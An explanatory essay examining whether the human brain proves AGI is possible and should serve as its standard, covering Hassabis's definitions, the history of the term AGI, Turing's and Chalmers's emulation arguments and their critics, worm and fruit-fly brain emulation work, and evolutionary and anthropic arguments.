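# The human brain as the existence proof and the standard for artificial general intelligence

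## What is AGI, and why is the human brain its reference point?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can handle a very wide range of intellectual tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays. This definition doesn't specify how wide the range must be or how well the system must perform, and most researchers use human beings as the standard for both. Many also argue that because the human brain has general intelligence, such intelligence is possible, and a machine should be able to have it too.

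Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who co-founded and runs the AI company Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. His most careful published wording is in Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation in the journal *Daedalus*, where he gives the reason that the brain is "the only existence proof that we know of so far" of general intelligence. In an interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, which Versolexis transcribed, he concluded more bluntly that the brain is therefore "the bar for what AGI should be".

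Hassabis sets a high standard for AGI. When the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked him about it in January 2026, he named a new theory of physics on the level of Einstein's, a new genre of art on the level of Picasso's or Mozart's, and the physical skill of elite athletes (Kantrowitz 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). Kantrowitz objected that people would call such a system superintelligent, meaning well beyond any human. Hassabis disagreed because individual humans have done these things, though rarely. In the *Daedalus* conversation, he proposed training an AI system only on what people knew by 1910 and testing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

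### What an existence proof leaves open

An existence proof shows that something is possible by giving an example of it. Anyone who sees a ship in a bottle knows that a ship too tall to fit through the bottle's neck can end up inside. But they can't tell just by looking how it was done (the builder folds the masts flat and raises them with threads once the hull is in), how many attempts failed, or whether they could make one themselves by a given date.

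The brain shows directly that matter in a certain arrangement can be intelligent. Because nobody made the brain, it does not directly show that people could arrange other matter to the same effect. Pennachin and Goertzel defended this further claim in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* by contrasting AGI with perpetual motion machines. They argued that established physical laws strongly imply that such machines are impossible, while nothing known to science rules out AGI, which makes it "merely an engineering problem", if a very difficult one. But the lack of a known obstacle does not demonstrate that AGI can be built, and some writers think they have found an obstacle. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because its makers would have to model systems of a kind that mathematics cannot adequately model. On that view, saying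 that brains are physical and physical systems are computable establishes nothing. The disagreement dates back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing argued that a digital computer could imitate a brain.

The existence of brains also does not show when AGI will arrive. A person could accept the existence proof and still expect AGI to take two hundred years. Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that it was five to ten years away. By May, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he was saying four years, or even sooner. His estimate shortened because his view of AI had changed. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he pointed to AI agents and their use of tools, which had begun to be useful in people's work, and to several developments that had come sooner than he expected.

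### Four uses of the brain

Nine years earlier, Hassabis had drawn a different conclusion from the same fact. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, a review in *Neuron*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) argued that the space of possible designs for a human-level general AI is vast, and that the designs that would work are probably very sparse in it. They considered it worth studying how the brain works because it is "the only existing proof that such an intelligence is even possible". Their argument uses the brain to guide the search for a design, while the 2026 bar is meant to establish when that search is finished.

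The brain can serve as proof that general intelligence is possible, as a guide to design, as the standard that an AI must meet, or as an estimate of the computation needed. Each use needs its own argument, but people easily shift from one to another because all four start from the same admired object.

The human brain proves that AGI is possible only if the brain's intelligence comes from physical workings that a machine could reproduce or replace. Human intelligence must also be general, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun disputes.

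A researcher who uses the brain as a guide to design has to show that the feature being copied contributes to intelligence and is not just a by-product of being made of cells. In the 2017 review, Hassabis and colleagues called biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement", and said that from an engineer's point of view only what works matters. They wanted to borrow the brain's algorithms and overall organisation, and cared less about the physical mechanism, unlike efforts such as the Blue Brain Project, which tried to mimic neural circuits closely. They expected the brain to provide new ideas and to support old ones, since finding a known algorithm in the brain would be a reason to keep working on it.

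Their favourite example was replay. When a rat runs through a maze, certain cells in its brain fire in sequence. The same sequence appears again while the rat rests, and if experimenters interfere with it, the rat does worse at the task afterwards. Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017), in *AI and Neuroscience*, describe how DeepMind used this principle in DQN, a program that learned to play many Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. DQN stored part of its past play and trained on it again later, so that long runs of similar moments didn't disrupt its learning. This is a good example, but advocates chose it from their successes, and a list of successes doesn't show how many neuroscience ideas researchers tried and dropped.

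Using the brain as the standard requires a reason to draw the line at the human level rather than above or below it. Hassabis told Manyika that we won't know for sure that a system is fully general until it matches everything we know the brain's architecture can do. This is a fair argument that matching the brain would be enough, but it doesn't show that anything less falls short of generality. A system that never founded a school of painting might still be general by any ordinary use of the word. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term AGI, went further, telling Musser in September 2026 that "the human level is an arbitrary point" (*AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, *Scientific American*).

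Hassabis's existence proof also doesn't fully meet the standard he sets for AGI. No single brain has done the work of both Einstein and Mozart, though many brains have each done a small part of what he asks for. Hassabis appeals to the "architecture" that all human brains share, but that amounts to a claim about what one brain could in principle have learned to do.

The estimate of computation depends on how much a brain computes and how much computation a machine would need to get the same results, and nobody can measure either directly. The machine might need far less than the brain if engineers find better methods than evolution did, or far more if their methods are worse. Even a computer as powerful as a brain would still need a program that produces those results.

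### Human-level and human-like

Human-level AI performs as well as humans, by whatever means, while human-like AI works by processes similar to those of the human mind or brain, at whatever level of performance. Writers on AGI often treat the two terms as synonyms. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, call the two "logically independent", and there are real systems with each property but not the other.

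Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, relied on human-written rules of thumb and a brute-force search through possible moves. It reached the level of the best human at chess, but it wasn't human-like. Hassabis, a student at the time, recalled in the Stanford conversation that Kasparov's brain had impressed him more than the machine, since it could compete with Deep Blue and also speak five languages and drive a car. ACT-R, a program framework that tries to model human psychology, is the opposite case. Pennachin and Goertzel thought it excellent for modelling how people perform fairly narrow tasks, but noted that many researchers thought it lacked an adequate mechanism for large-scale creative thinking.

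Researchers disagree about whether AGI should be defined by what a system can do or by how closely its organisation resembles a human's. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) consider only what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so. They expect that some aspects of human cognition will be irrelevant to machines and that machines will have cognitive processes humans lack. Subasioglu and Subasioglu want AGI to be human-like in its organisation, and their best argument is that a definition based on performance gives engineers no idea what to build. That seems right, but it is a weak objection, because a definition can set a goal without explaining how to reach it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) adds that the choice depends on values as well as facts, since anyone who dismisses processes because performance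 is what is useful must already have decided whom the system should be useful to, and for what.

Most AGI researchers have not tried to copy the brain closely, which Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes as "a quite small minority approach." They look for general principles behind what the brain does and implement them in whatever way suits a digital computer.

### Neural networks, training and language models

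Today's leading AI systems are partly human-like and partly alien. They are neural networks, which owe their name and origins to brain research. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of artificial neurons that could compute logical functions, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt proposed a way for such a network to learn from corrections. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a new number. The weights determine what the network does. A large network has billions of them, and nobody sets them by hand.

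Training sets the network's weights. Developers give the network an example, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and change each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates the direction of each change, even for a network with many layers. In reinforcement learning, which has roots in the study of animal conditioning, the network gets a reward, such as points in a game, instead of being shown the right answer.

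A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. To write, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google pointed out to Musser that predicting tokens well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and that a model that has mastered it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Developers then train the model further, partly on people's judgements of its answers. After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, whereas a brain keeps learning throughout life. In 2026 Hassabis put this "continual learning" high on his list of what AI systems still lacked.

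### Where the term came from

The goal of AGI is much older than the term. Wang and Goertzel recount in *Introduction* that the founders of AI, in the mid-twentieth century, wanted to build "thinking machines" with a capacity comparable to that of the human mind. Early attempts failed to achieve this, including the General Problem Solver, a program that broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Most of the field grew wary of such ambitions and turned to specific problems that it could solve.

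The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which is about how new technology might set off an arms race. Gubrud needed a term for machines that could run mines and factories, fly aircraft and plan battles without people. He defined them as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that are usable wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human intelligence. Three of the brain's four uses are already in the paper. Gubrud uses the brain as the standard for these systems and says engineers might model their designs on it, but need not. He also uses it in forecasting, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec's extrapolation that computers would equal brains in power, for the same cost, within a few decades.

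The people who made the term famous hadn't read Gubrud's paper when they chose it. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and would later co-found DeepMind with Hassabis, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, one of whom is Legg, date this to 2001; Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers it as "2002 or so". Goertzel didn't love the phrase, but the rival "strong AI" seemed to disparage existing programs as weak and already had another meaning in philosophy. Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* came out in November 2006 with a 2007 copyright date. Someone pointed Goertzel to Gubrud's paper a few years after the title was chosen.

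The definition that Burnell and colleagues quote from that book requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was made. It doesn't mention humans. In their opening chapter, however, the editors drew up a list of requirements based partly on human psychology, and conceded that the list might be "a little too anthropomorphic". So the human standard was part of Gubrud's version of the term, but at most partly present in the version that caught on. By 2026 Legg and his co-authors at Google DeepMind were calling human capabilities "a key reference point".

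The researchers around Goertzel used the term AGI to signal that they were still pursuing AI's original goal. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, people considered anyone who even talked about making a machine that really thinks "a nutcase". Companies later adopted the term. Hassabis and his partners pitched DeepMind to investors in 2010 with a plan to "solve intelligence", by which they meant building AGI, and OpenAI's charter defined AGI in terms of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. As money came in, people grew suspicious of the term. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites the AI Now Institute's verdict that AGI is "purely a marketing term". Hassabis told Kantrowitz that it shouldn't become one, and that there had always been a scientific definition. There had been at least two, and they already differed on whether to include the human brain.

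## Does the brain show that a machine could match human intelligence?

In a 1951 BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, the mathematician Alan Turing gave the classic argument that a machine could do what the brain does. People often called the first computers "mechanical brains", and Turing supposed that most scientists thought this a newspaper stunt. He thought the name fairly described what computers could do, though not how people then used them.

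### Turing's argument

Turing relied on a property of digital computers that he called universality, meaning that a computer can take the place of any machine that accepts data and later prints out results. The programmer only has to make the computer work out what the other machine would do in given circumstances and print the same answers. Turing had proved a mathematical version of this in 1936, when he described a single machine that could carry out the instructions of any other computing machine if they were included in its input. If the brains of animals and people are machines of this sort, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain.

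Turing acknowledged that critics could reasonably challenge several of his assumptions. One was that a calculation could predict the brain's behaviour, at least in principle. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had denied this, because quantum mechanics makes some physical events unpredictable. Another was that the computer would have enough storage and speed. Turing thought the computers of 1951 might well be fast enough, but that imitating a human brain would probably take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester. The machine wouldn't have to be more complicated, because all the extra complication would go into the program.

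Turing gave a partial answer to Eddington while discussing free will. A programmer could attach something like a roulette wheel or a supply of radium to the computer, which would make its behaviour unpredictable too. The computer would then not do exactly what a particular brain would have done, but to behave like a brain it only has to do the sort of thing that a brain might do.

Turing agreed with critics who said that computers might one day behave like brains but that "we do not at present know how this should be done". He compared writing the necessary program to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, with too little paper and no idea what to put on it. The shortage of paper stands for the shortage of storage, which Turing regarded as the lesser difficulty. He guessed that someone would find the program, that the work would resemble teaching, and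 that by the end of the century it would be extremely difficult to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's. Nothing in the argument from universality supports that date.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument in *The Singularity* (2010) as a list of premises, so that an opponent would have to say which one was false:

1. The human brain is a machine.
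2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers concluded that there will be AI before long unless disasters, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stop people from using the capacity to emulate a brain. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers used "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries.

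Biology and physics support the premise that the brain is a machine. Every organ of the body appears to be a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, and Chalmers saw no reason to make an exception for the brain. He gave two reasons to think that people will be able to emulate it. First, a computer can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and a close enough simulation of all the processes in a machine is an emulation of the machine. Second, scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no apparent limit. The premise that an emulation would be AI is nearly true by definition, since an emulated brain would behave roughly as humans do.

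Chalmers's appeal to physics improves on Turing, who had assumed that a calculation could predict the brain's behaviour. But it supports only the claim that an emulation is possible. Simulating every particle in a brain would take too much computation to be practical, so whether we can build an emulation "before long" depends on how much detail it can leave out, and physics doesn't settle that.

Emulation also seems to avoid Turing's main difficulty, which was that the programmer had to know what to write. An engineer who emulates a brain could copy it neuron by neuron without knowing why it is intelligent, as a scribe can copy a book in a language he can't read.

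### Objections about computation

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, which contradicts the premise that the brain is a machine. He relied on Kurt Gödel's theorem that for any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic, there is a true statement the system can't prove. Lucas reasoned that a machine can't go beyond such a system, while a person can look at the system from outside and see that the statement is true. The usual reply is that a person can see this only if they know the system is consistent, and nobody knows that about a system complicated enough to describe a human mind.

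The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972) and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose (1994) argued that no computational machine could ever emulate human thought, which contradicts the premise that people will be able to emulate the brain. Dreyfus held that the brain does not work by applying rules to symbols, and Penrose that it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

Chalmers thinks Lucas, Dreyfus and Penrose are all wrong, but he replies that even if they are right, an artificial system does not have to be a classical computer, or any kind of computer. Penrose accepted that the brain is a mechanical system, so engineers might build a device that uses the same quantum processes as the brain. Dreyfus accepted that the brain might run on processes below the level of symbols, such as those in neural networks, and engineers might build those too.

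This argument works very well against Dreyfus, because engineers have since built enormous neural networks that run on ordinary digital computers. It works less well against Penrose. If he is right, AGI is still possible, but Turing's conclusion is false, because no digital computer could behave like a brain, whatever its program. AGI would then require a new kind of machine, based on physics that nobody has yet worked out.

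### Would an emulation have a mind?

The philosophers John Searle (1980) and Ned Block (1981) objected to the premise that an emulated brain would be AI. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The man's answers are excellent, but he doesn't understand them, and Searle thought a computer running a program wouldn't understand its answers either. Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible typed conversation of a given length, so it could converse as well as a person just by looking up replies.

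Chalmers believes that a system which duplicated a brain's internal computational structure, and not just its outputs, would also have the important inner aspects of a mind. On that view Block's machine is not a good test, since it doesn't emulate any of the brain's internal processes. But Chalmers's argument doesn't rely on this, because he measures intelligence entirely by behaviour and dispositions to behave. He points out that a system with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

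Defining intelligence by behaviour is reasonable here because most definitions of AGI also concern what a system can do. But under this definition, the emulation argument no longer shows that a machine could understand anything or have experiences. Anyone who cites the brain as proof of either needs a further argument, such as the one Chalmers makes about computational structure.

Dualists object that the brain isn't a machine, or not only a machine. Some, in the tradition of René Descartes, hold that the mind is nonphysical but affects the brain. If they are right, and if nobody can emulate or artificially create the nonphysical part, human-level AI may be impossible. Chalmers called this perhaps the most important objection left. He is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he saw little evidence that nonphysical processes act on neurons, and thought that even if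 they do, a machine might be able to play the same role. He wouldn't call the matter "entirely settled", but it would take a remarkable discovery to cast much doubt on it, since neuroscientists have never found a neuron that fires without a physical cause.

### Can mathematics model a brain?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith deny Turing's assumption that a calculation could predict the brain's behaviour, and conclude that AGI is therefore impossible. They give their full argument in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. The computer scientist William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, reconstructed and criticised their argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023).

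Landgrebe and Smith hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. They argue that no such model is possible, because the brain is a complex system and no model can predict complex systems well enough. Averages over space and time lose information that matters in these systems, and what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. Measurements of past behaviour therefore yield no stable pattern for a statistical model to fit. They add that even an approximate model will fail, because its errors will grow exponentially. They regard turbulence in a fluid as one of the simplest cases.

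Rapaport distinguishes between two claims that Landgrebe and Smith conflate in their book: that no mathematics known today can model complex systems, and that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith assert the stronger claim and compare it to Turing's halting problem. There is a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but they have no proof of their claim. They appeal to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they say ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics, and they keep writing "existing" or "known" where the stronger claim requires "possible". Rapaport also found that a textbook they cite as an authority on complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic.

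Rapaport also thinks Landgrebe and Smith ask for too much precision. Human beings cope with a complex world using partial and often mistaken models of it, and nobody concludes that they lack intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but Rapaport would settle for fewer serious accidents than human drivers have. He doubts that AGI requires emulation, since it only has to perform within the range of human ability, by whatever means.

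Weather simulations help show why the growth of errors matters less than Landgrebe and Smith suppose. The atmosphere is turbulent, so a forecast for a particular day next month is nearly worthless. But a simulated atmosphere keeps producing realistic storms long after it has stopped matching the real one. An emulated brain could drift from its original in the same way and still behave like a person's. It might also drift into something like a seizure, and only an experiment could show which would happen.

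Landgrebe and Smith considered mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and they thought it impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Language models trained on collected text now hold long conversations on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that this is not mastery, but it is far more than their argument led anyone to expect.

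### The worm

Researchers have been trying to emulate small brains for decades. The best survey of their progress, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem. It distinguishes strictly between simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, and emulation, which matches them by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it had none.

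The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has only 300 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published its connectome, the wiring diagram of a nervous system, after 15 years of work in which they traced neurons by hand with coloured pens through printed electron micrographs. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses (junctions where one neuron releases a chemical that affects another) and 600 gap junctions, where cells connect electrically. An ordinary home computer has ample power to simulate a network of that size, but forty years after the connectome was published, nobody has a simulation that does everything a worm does.

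OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, simulates the worm from its ion channels (the pores that let electric current through a cell's membrane) up to its muscles. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its virtual worm can crawl. In the version they describe, signals pass from the nervous system to the body but not back, so the worm moves without sensing anything. It doesn't follow chemicals or temperatures, and it doesn't learn. Experimenters have measured only a few of the worm's ion channels directly, so the project had to infer others from different species.

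BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of a worm, simulates how the brain, body and surroundings affect one another. The simulated worm has 96 muscles and zigzags realistically towards a chemical attractant, which is its only behaviour. But the model includes only 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, and its developers checked just five of those individually against recordings from real cells. They also didn't measure the strengths of the connections, but adjusted them until the network's activity resembled that of a living worm.

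Quilee Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modeling the biological detail. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. If accuracy keeps improving with data at the same rate, predicting two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. This is a simulation in the strict sense, but it does not include the worm's senses or movements.

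All this work lacks data, even on the worm, for which there is enough computing capacity. A connectome records which neurons touch, but not how each one responds to its inputs. Nobody has recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once. When one team stimulated neurons with light and tracked the effects across 23,433 pairs, the signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. The 2025 survey found no worm simulation that includes the neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals.

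Some of the missing detail may not matter. Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in up to half of their synaptic connections and still both show typical worm behavior.

### The fruit fly

Fruit flies have more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, but a much cruder model has worked surprisingly well for them. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated about 127,000 neurons using the connectome of an adult fly's central brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, which leak away over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons determines how strongly one affects the other, and the chemical a neuron is predicted to release determines whether it excites or inhibits. The researchers took nearly all the other values from earlier work, set only the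 effect of a single synapse themselves, and did not train the model.

They switched on the neurons that taste sugar and watched a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. The motor neuron fired in every run. When they shuffled the strengths of the connections at random, it fired in only one run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's wiring. They then compared the model with living flies, in many cases using light to switch particular neurons on or off, and 91% of 164 predictions were correct.

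That figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is. Many of the predictions came from a screen of 106 types of neuron, most of which have no effect on the proboscis. The model got 101 of them right, but guessing "no effect" every time would have got 92 right. Without the screen, the model's accuracy was 84%. Its most impressive success was the discovery that a group of taste neurons, which earlier work had linked to an attraction to low salt, suppresses feeding. The model predicted this, and experiments on living flies confirmed it.

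Shiu and colleagues tested the model on feeding and antenna cleaning, which rely on two fairly simple circuits that run from sensation to movement. They left out gap junctions, neuron shapes, long-range neuropeptides and internal states such as hunger. Every neuron in the model is also silent until something excites it. In a real brain, one neuron can activate another by shutting off a third that was holding it back. The model can't reproduce this without some other input, and its prediction was wrong for at least one type of neuron that may work this way.

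In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems, whose team includes Shiu, attached this model to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company had announced a complete brain emulation that produced several behaviours. In a video, the virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean off virtual dust, and eats.

The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes much more modest claims. The brain model and the body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. More than 1,000 neurons carry commands down from a real fly's brain, but the system uses only a handful of them. The team set by hand how activity in each affects speed or turning, and separate controllers, already trained to imitate walking flies, move the legs. Signals from the eyes reach the brain model but barely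 influence what the virtual fly does. The model largely omits learning and hormonal changes. Eon Systems warns against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. The walking is a simulation by the definition that Zanichelli and colleagues (including Shiu) use, because the virtual legs don't move for the same reasons as a real fly's.

Maps of brains have improved faster than working models of them. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. It contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and programmers soon had it "playing" video games such as Doom. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*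 (2026). Most of those whose code he could find had no complete loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the fly that plays Beat Saber, a rhythm game, said that it had learned only one track, couldn't play others, and made little use of what it saw. Mineault concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

Another map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, traces how the fly's nervous system connects with the rest of its body, which earlier maps had omitted. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes local circuits that coordinate behaviour together rather than under a central controller. If human bodies work similarly, the machine that Chalmers wants to emulate may include more of the body than the brain.

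### From flies to people

Mammal brains are much harder to reconstruct. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is about the same size, and people have fully checked the tracing of just 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Supercomputers have run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain, but these test feasibility using simplified neurons, and their wiring can't be copied from a real person's because nobody has mapped a whole human brain.

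Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of mapping at about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of one human brain would cost more than eight trillion dollars. The images would take up at least two zettabytes, or two trillion gigabytes, before compression. Automatic tracing keeps reducing the cost, and the survey finds no fundamental limit on mapping a dead brain, which researchers can slice and photograph for as long as they like. But physical limits make it hard to record every neuron in a living mammal's brain. Researchers building an emulation would therefore have to work out how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably even in the worm.

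Neuroscientists are divided on whether a brain's structure would be enough to emulate it. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 of them how likely it was that the structure of a perfectly preserved brain could in theory yield a successful emulation. The median answer was about 40%. When asked whether someone could decode any long-term memories from such a brain, respondents gave answers that clustered around 10% and 75%, so few were near the median of 41%. The median predictions for when emulation would happen were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for humans.

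These numbers deserve only moderate weight. About one in thirteen of the invited scientists responded, and their answers date from 2024. The question about preserved brains also involves a harder task than the emulation argument, because it is about rebuilding one particular brain from a snapshot of its structure. Chalmers's argument requires only a system that behaves roughly as humans do, and the system's makers could combine data from many brains, living and dead.

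### What follows from the argument

A lack of measurements explains well enough why attempts to emulate the worm's brain have failed so far, so these failures do not refute the premise that people could emulate a brain. The fly model gives the premise some support, because it predicted a good deal from wiring and a very simple model of the neuron. But none of these models learns as an animal does, and most of what people mean by human intelligence depends on learning.

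If the brain is a physical system, and a calculation or other artificial process can approximate what it does, then an artificial system could match human behaviour. There are good reasons to accept both conditions, and that is enough to reject the claim that AGI is impossible in principle. This conclusion matters because able people have defended that claim for more than sixty years.

The argument doesn't show how to build a machine that matches human intelligence, or put any limit on the resources needed. Chalmers mentioned direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution as alternatives to emulation, and left open which would work. Even a perfect emulation of a brain would be only as intelligent as the original, although faster hardware could make it think faster.

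The brain's existence also doesn't show when a machine might match human intelligence. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He based this on the history of AI research, which he thought had been held up by a lack of the right algorithms.

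## Does the evolution of brains show that engineers can build AGI?

The evolutionary argument is that natural selection produced human intelligence without a plan or foresight, so engineers, who have both, should be able to produce it too. Hans Moravec wrote in 1976 that the existence of intelligent animals should give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He compared AI to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people managed it.

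Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution produced it, people can produce AI within centuries. He noted that someone could resist the argument by holding that evolution had supernatural help, that it required a history too complicated to duplicate, or that it needed an enormous amount of luck. In response, he added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, which makes it more plausible that people could do the same. But anyone who thinks evolution was extraordinarily lucky will now deny that it produced intelligence nonmiraculously, and luck is difficult to rule out.

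### Two versions of the argument

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two arguments that are easily confused. According to the argument from problem difficulty, evolution is evidence of how hard it is to design intelligence by any method. If a blind process found a workable design, such designs can't be very rare or hard to find, and engineers will probably find one too.

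An evolutionary algorithm generates many candidate programs, tests them, keeps the best and makes altered copies of those for the next round. According to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers with fast enough computers could repeat this process until they had matched the work of natural selection, and they should then get similar results.

Each argument depends on the assumption that human intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. The argument from evolutionary algorithms also requires that engineers will have enough computing power. The argument from problem difficulty also requires that engineers can solve any problem that would not be very hard for evolution. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the evidence for this has to come from somewhere other than evolution, such as the record of AI research. Someone who already expects engineers to solve even problems that defeat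 natural selection wouldn't need the argument.

### Why observers always find that intelligence evolved

Human intelligence did evolve, which seems to show that its evolution wasn't very hard. Shulman and Bostrom explain why this doesn't follow by comparing two scenarios. In one, there are many simple algorithms for intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from the most primitive nervous systems to brains like ours, and human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the other, workable algorithms are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and intelligence evolves on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. (The number is absurdly large on purpose. The observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms.)

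Everyone who wonders about the evolution of intelligence lives on a planet where it happened, whether it was likely or unlikely to happen. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Similarly, someone who interviewed only lottery winners would find that everyone they interviewed had won, whatever the odds.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the bias. One proposal, the self-sampling assumption, is that observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in their reference class, which might be all humans or all evolved intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption adds that, other things being equal, your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over those on which few do.

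Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people and puts them in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into the other rooms. Consider a person who knows all this but hasn't yet seen their room number:

- With self-sampling alone, heads and tails are still equally likely, since everybody would be in this position either way.
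- With self-indication added, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it would put 100 times as many people in this position. The probability of tails is 100/101, or about 99%.

Now the person looks at the door and sees the number 7. If the coin landed heads, everyone has a number from 1 to 10, and if it landed tails, only 1% of people do. Self-sampling alone therefore gives heads a probability of 100/101. With self-indication, seeing the 7 cancels the earlier shift toward tails, so the probability of heads is one half.

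The same reasoning applies to planets. Suppose that there are 1,000 planets with life, and that intelligence evolves either on all of them (easy evolution) or on just one (hard evolution). Suppose also that both possibilities initially seem equally likely and that every civilisation has the same number of people. Under self-sampling the odds stay even, because intelligent beings are certain to find that intelligence evolved on their own planet. Under self-indication the odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour of easy evolution. With 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets instead of 1,000, these odds outweigh almost any contrary evidence. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if everything else we knew made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as probable as easy evolution, a believer in self-indication should still happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that hard evolution was false.

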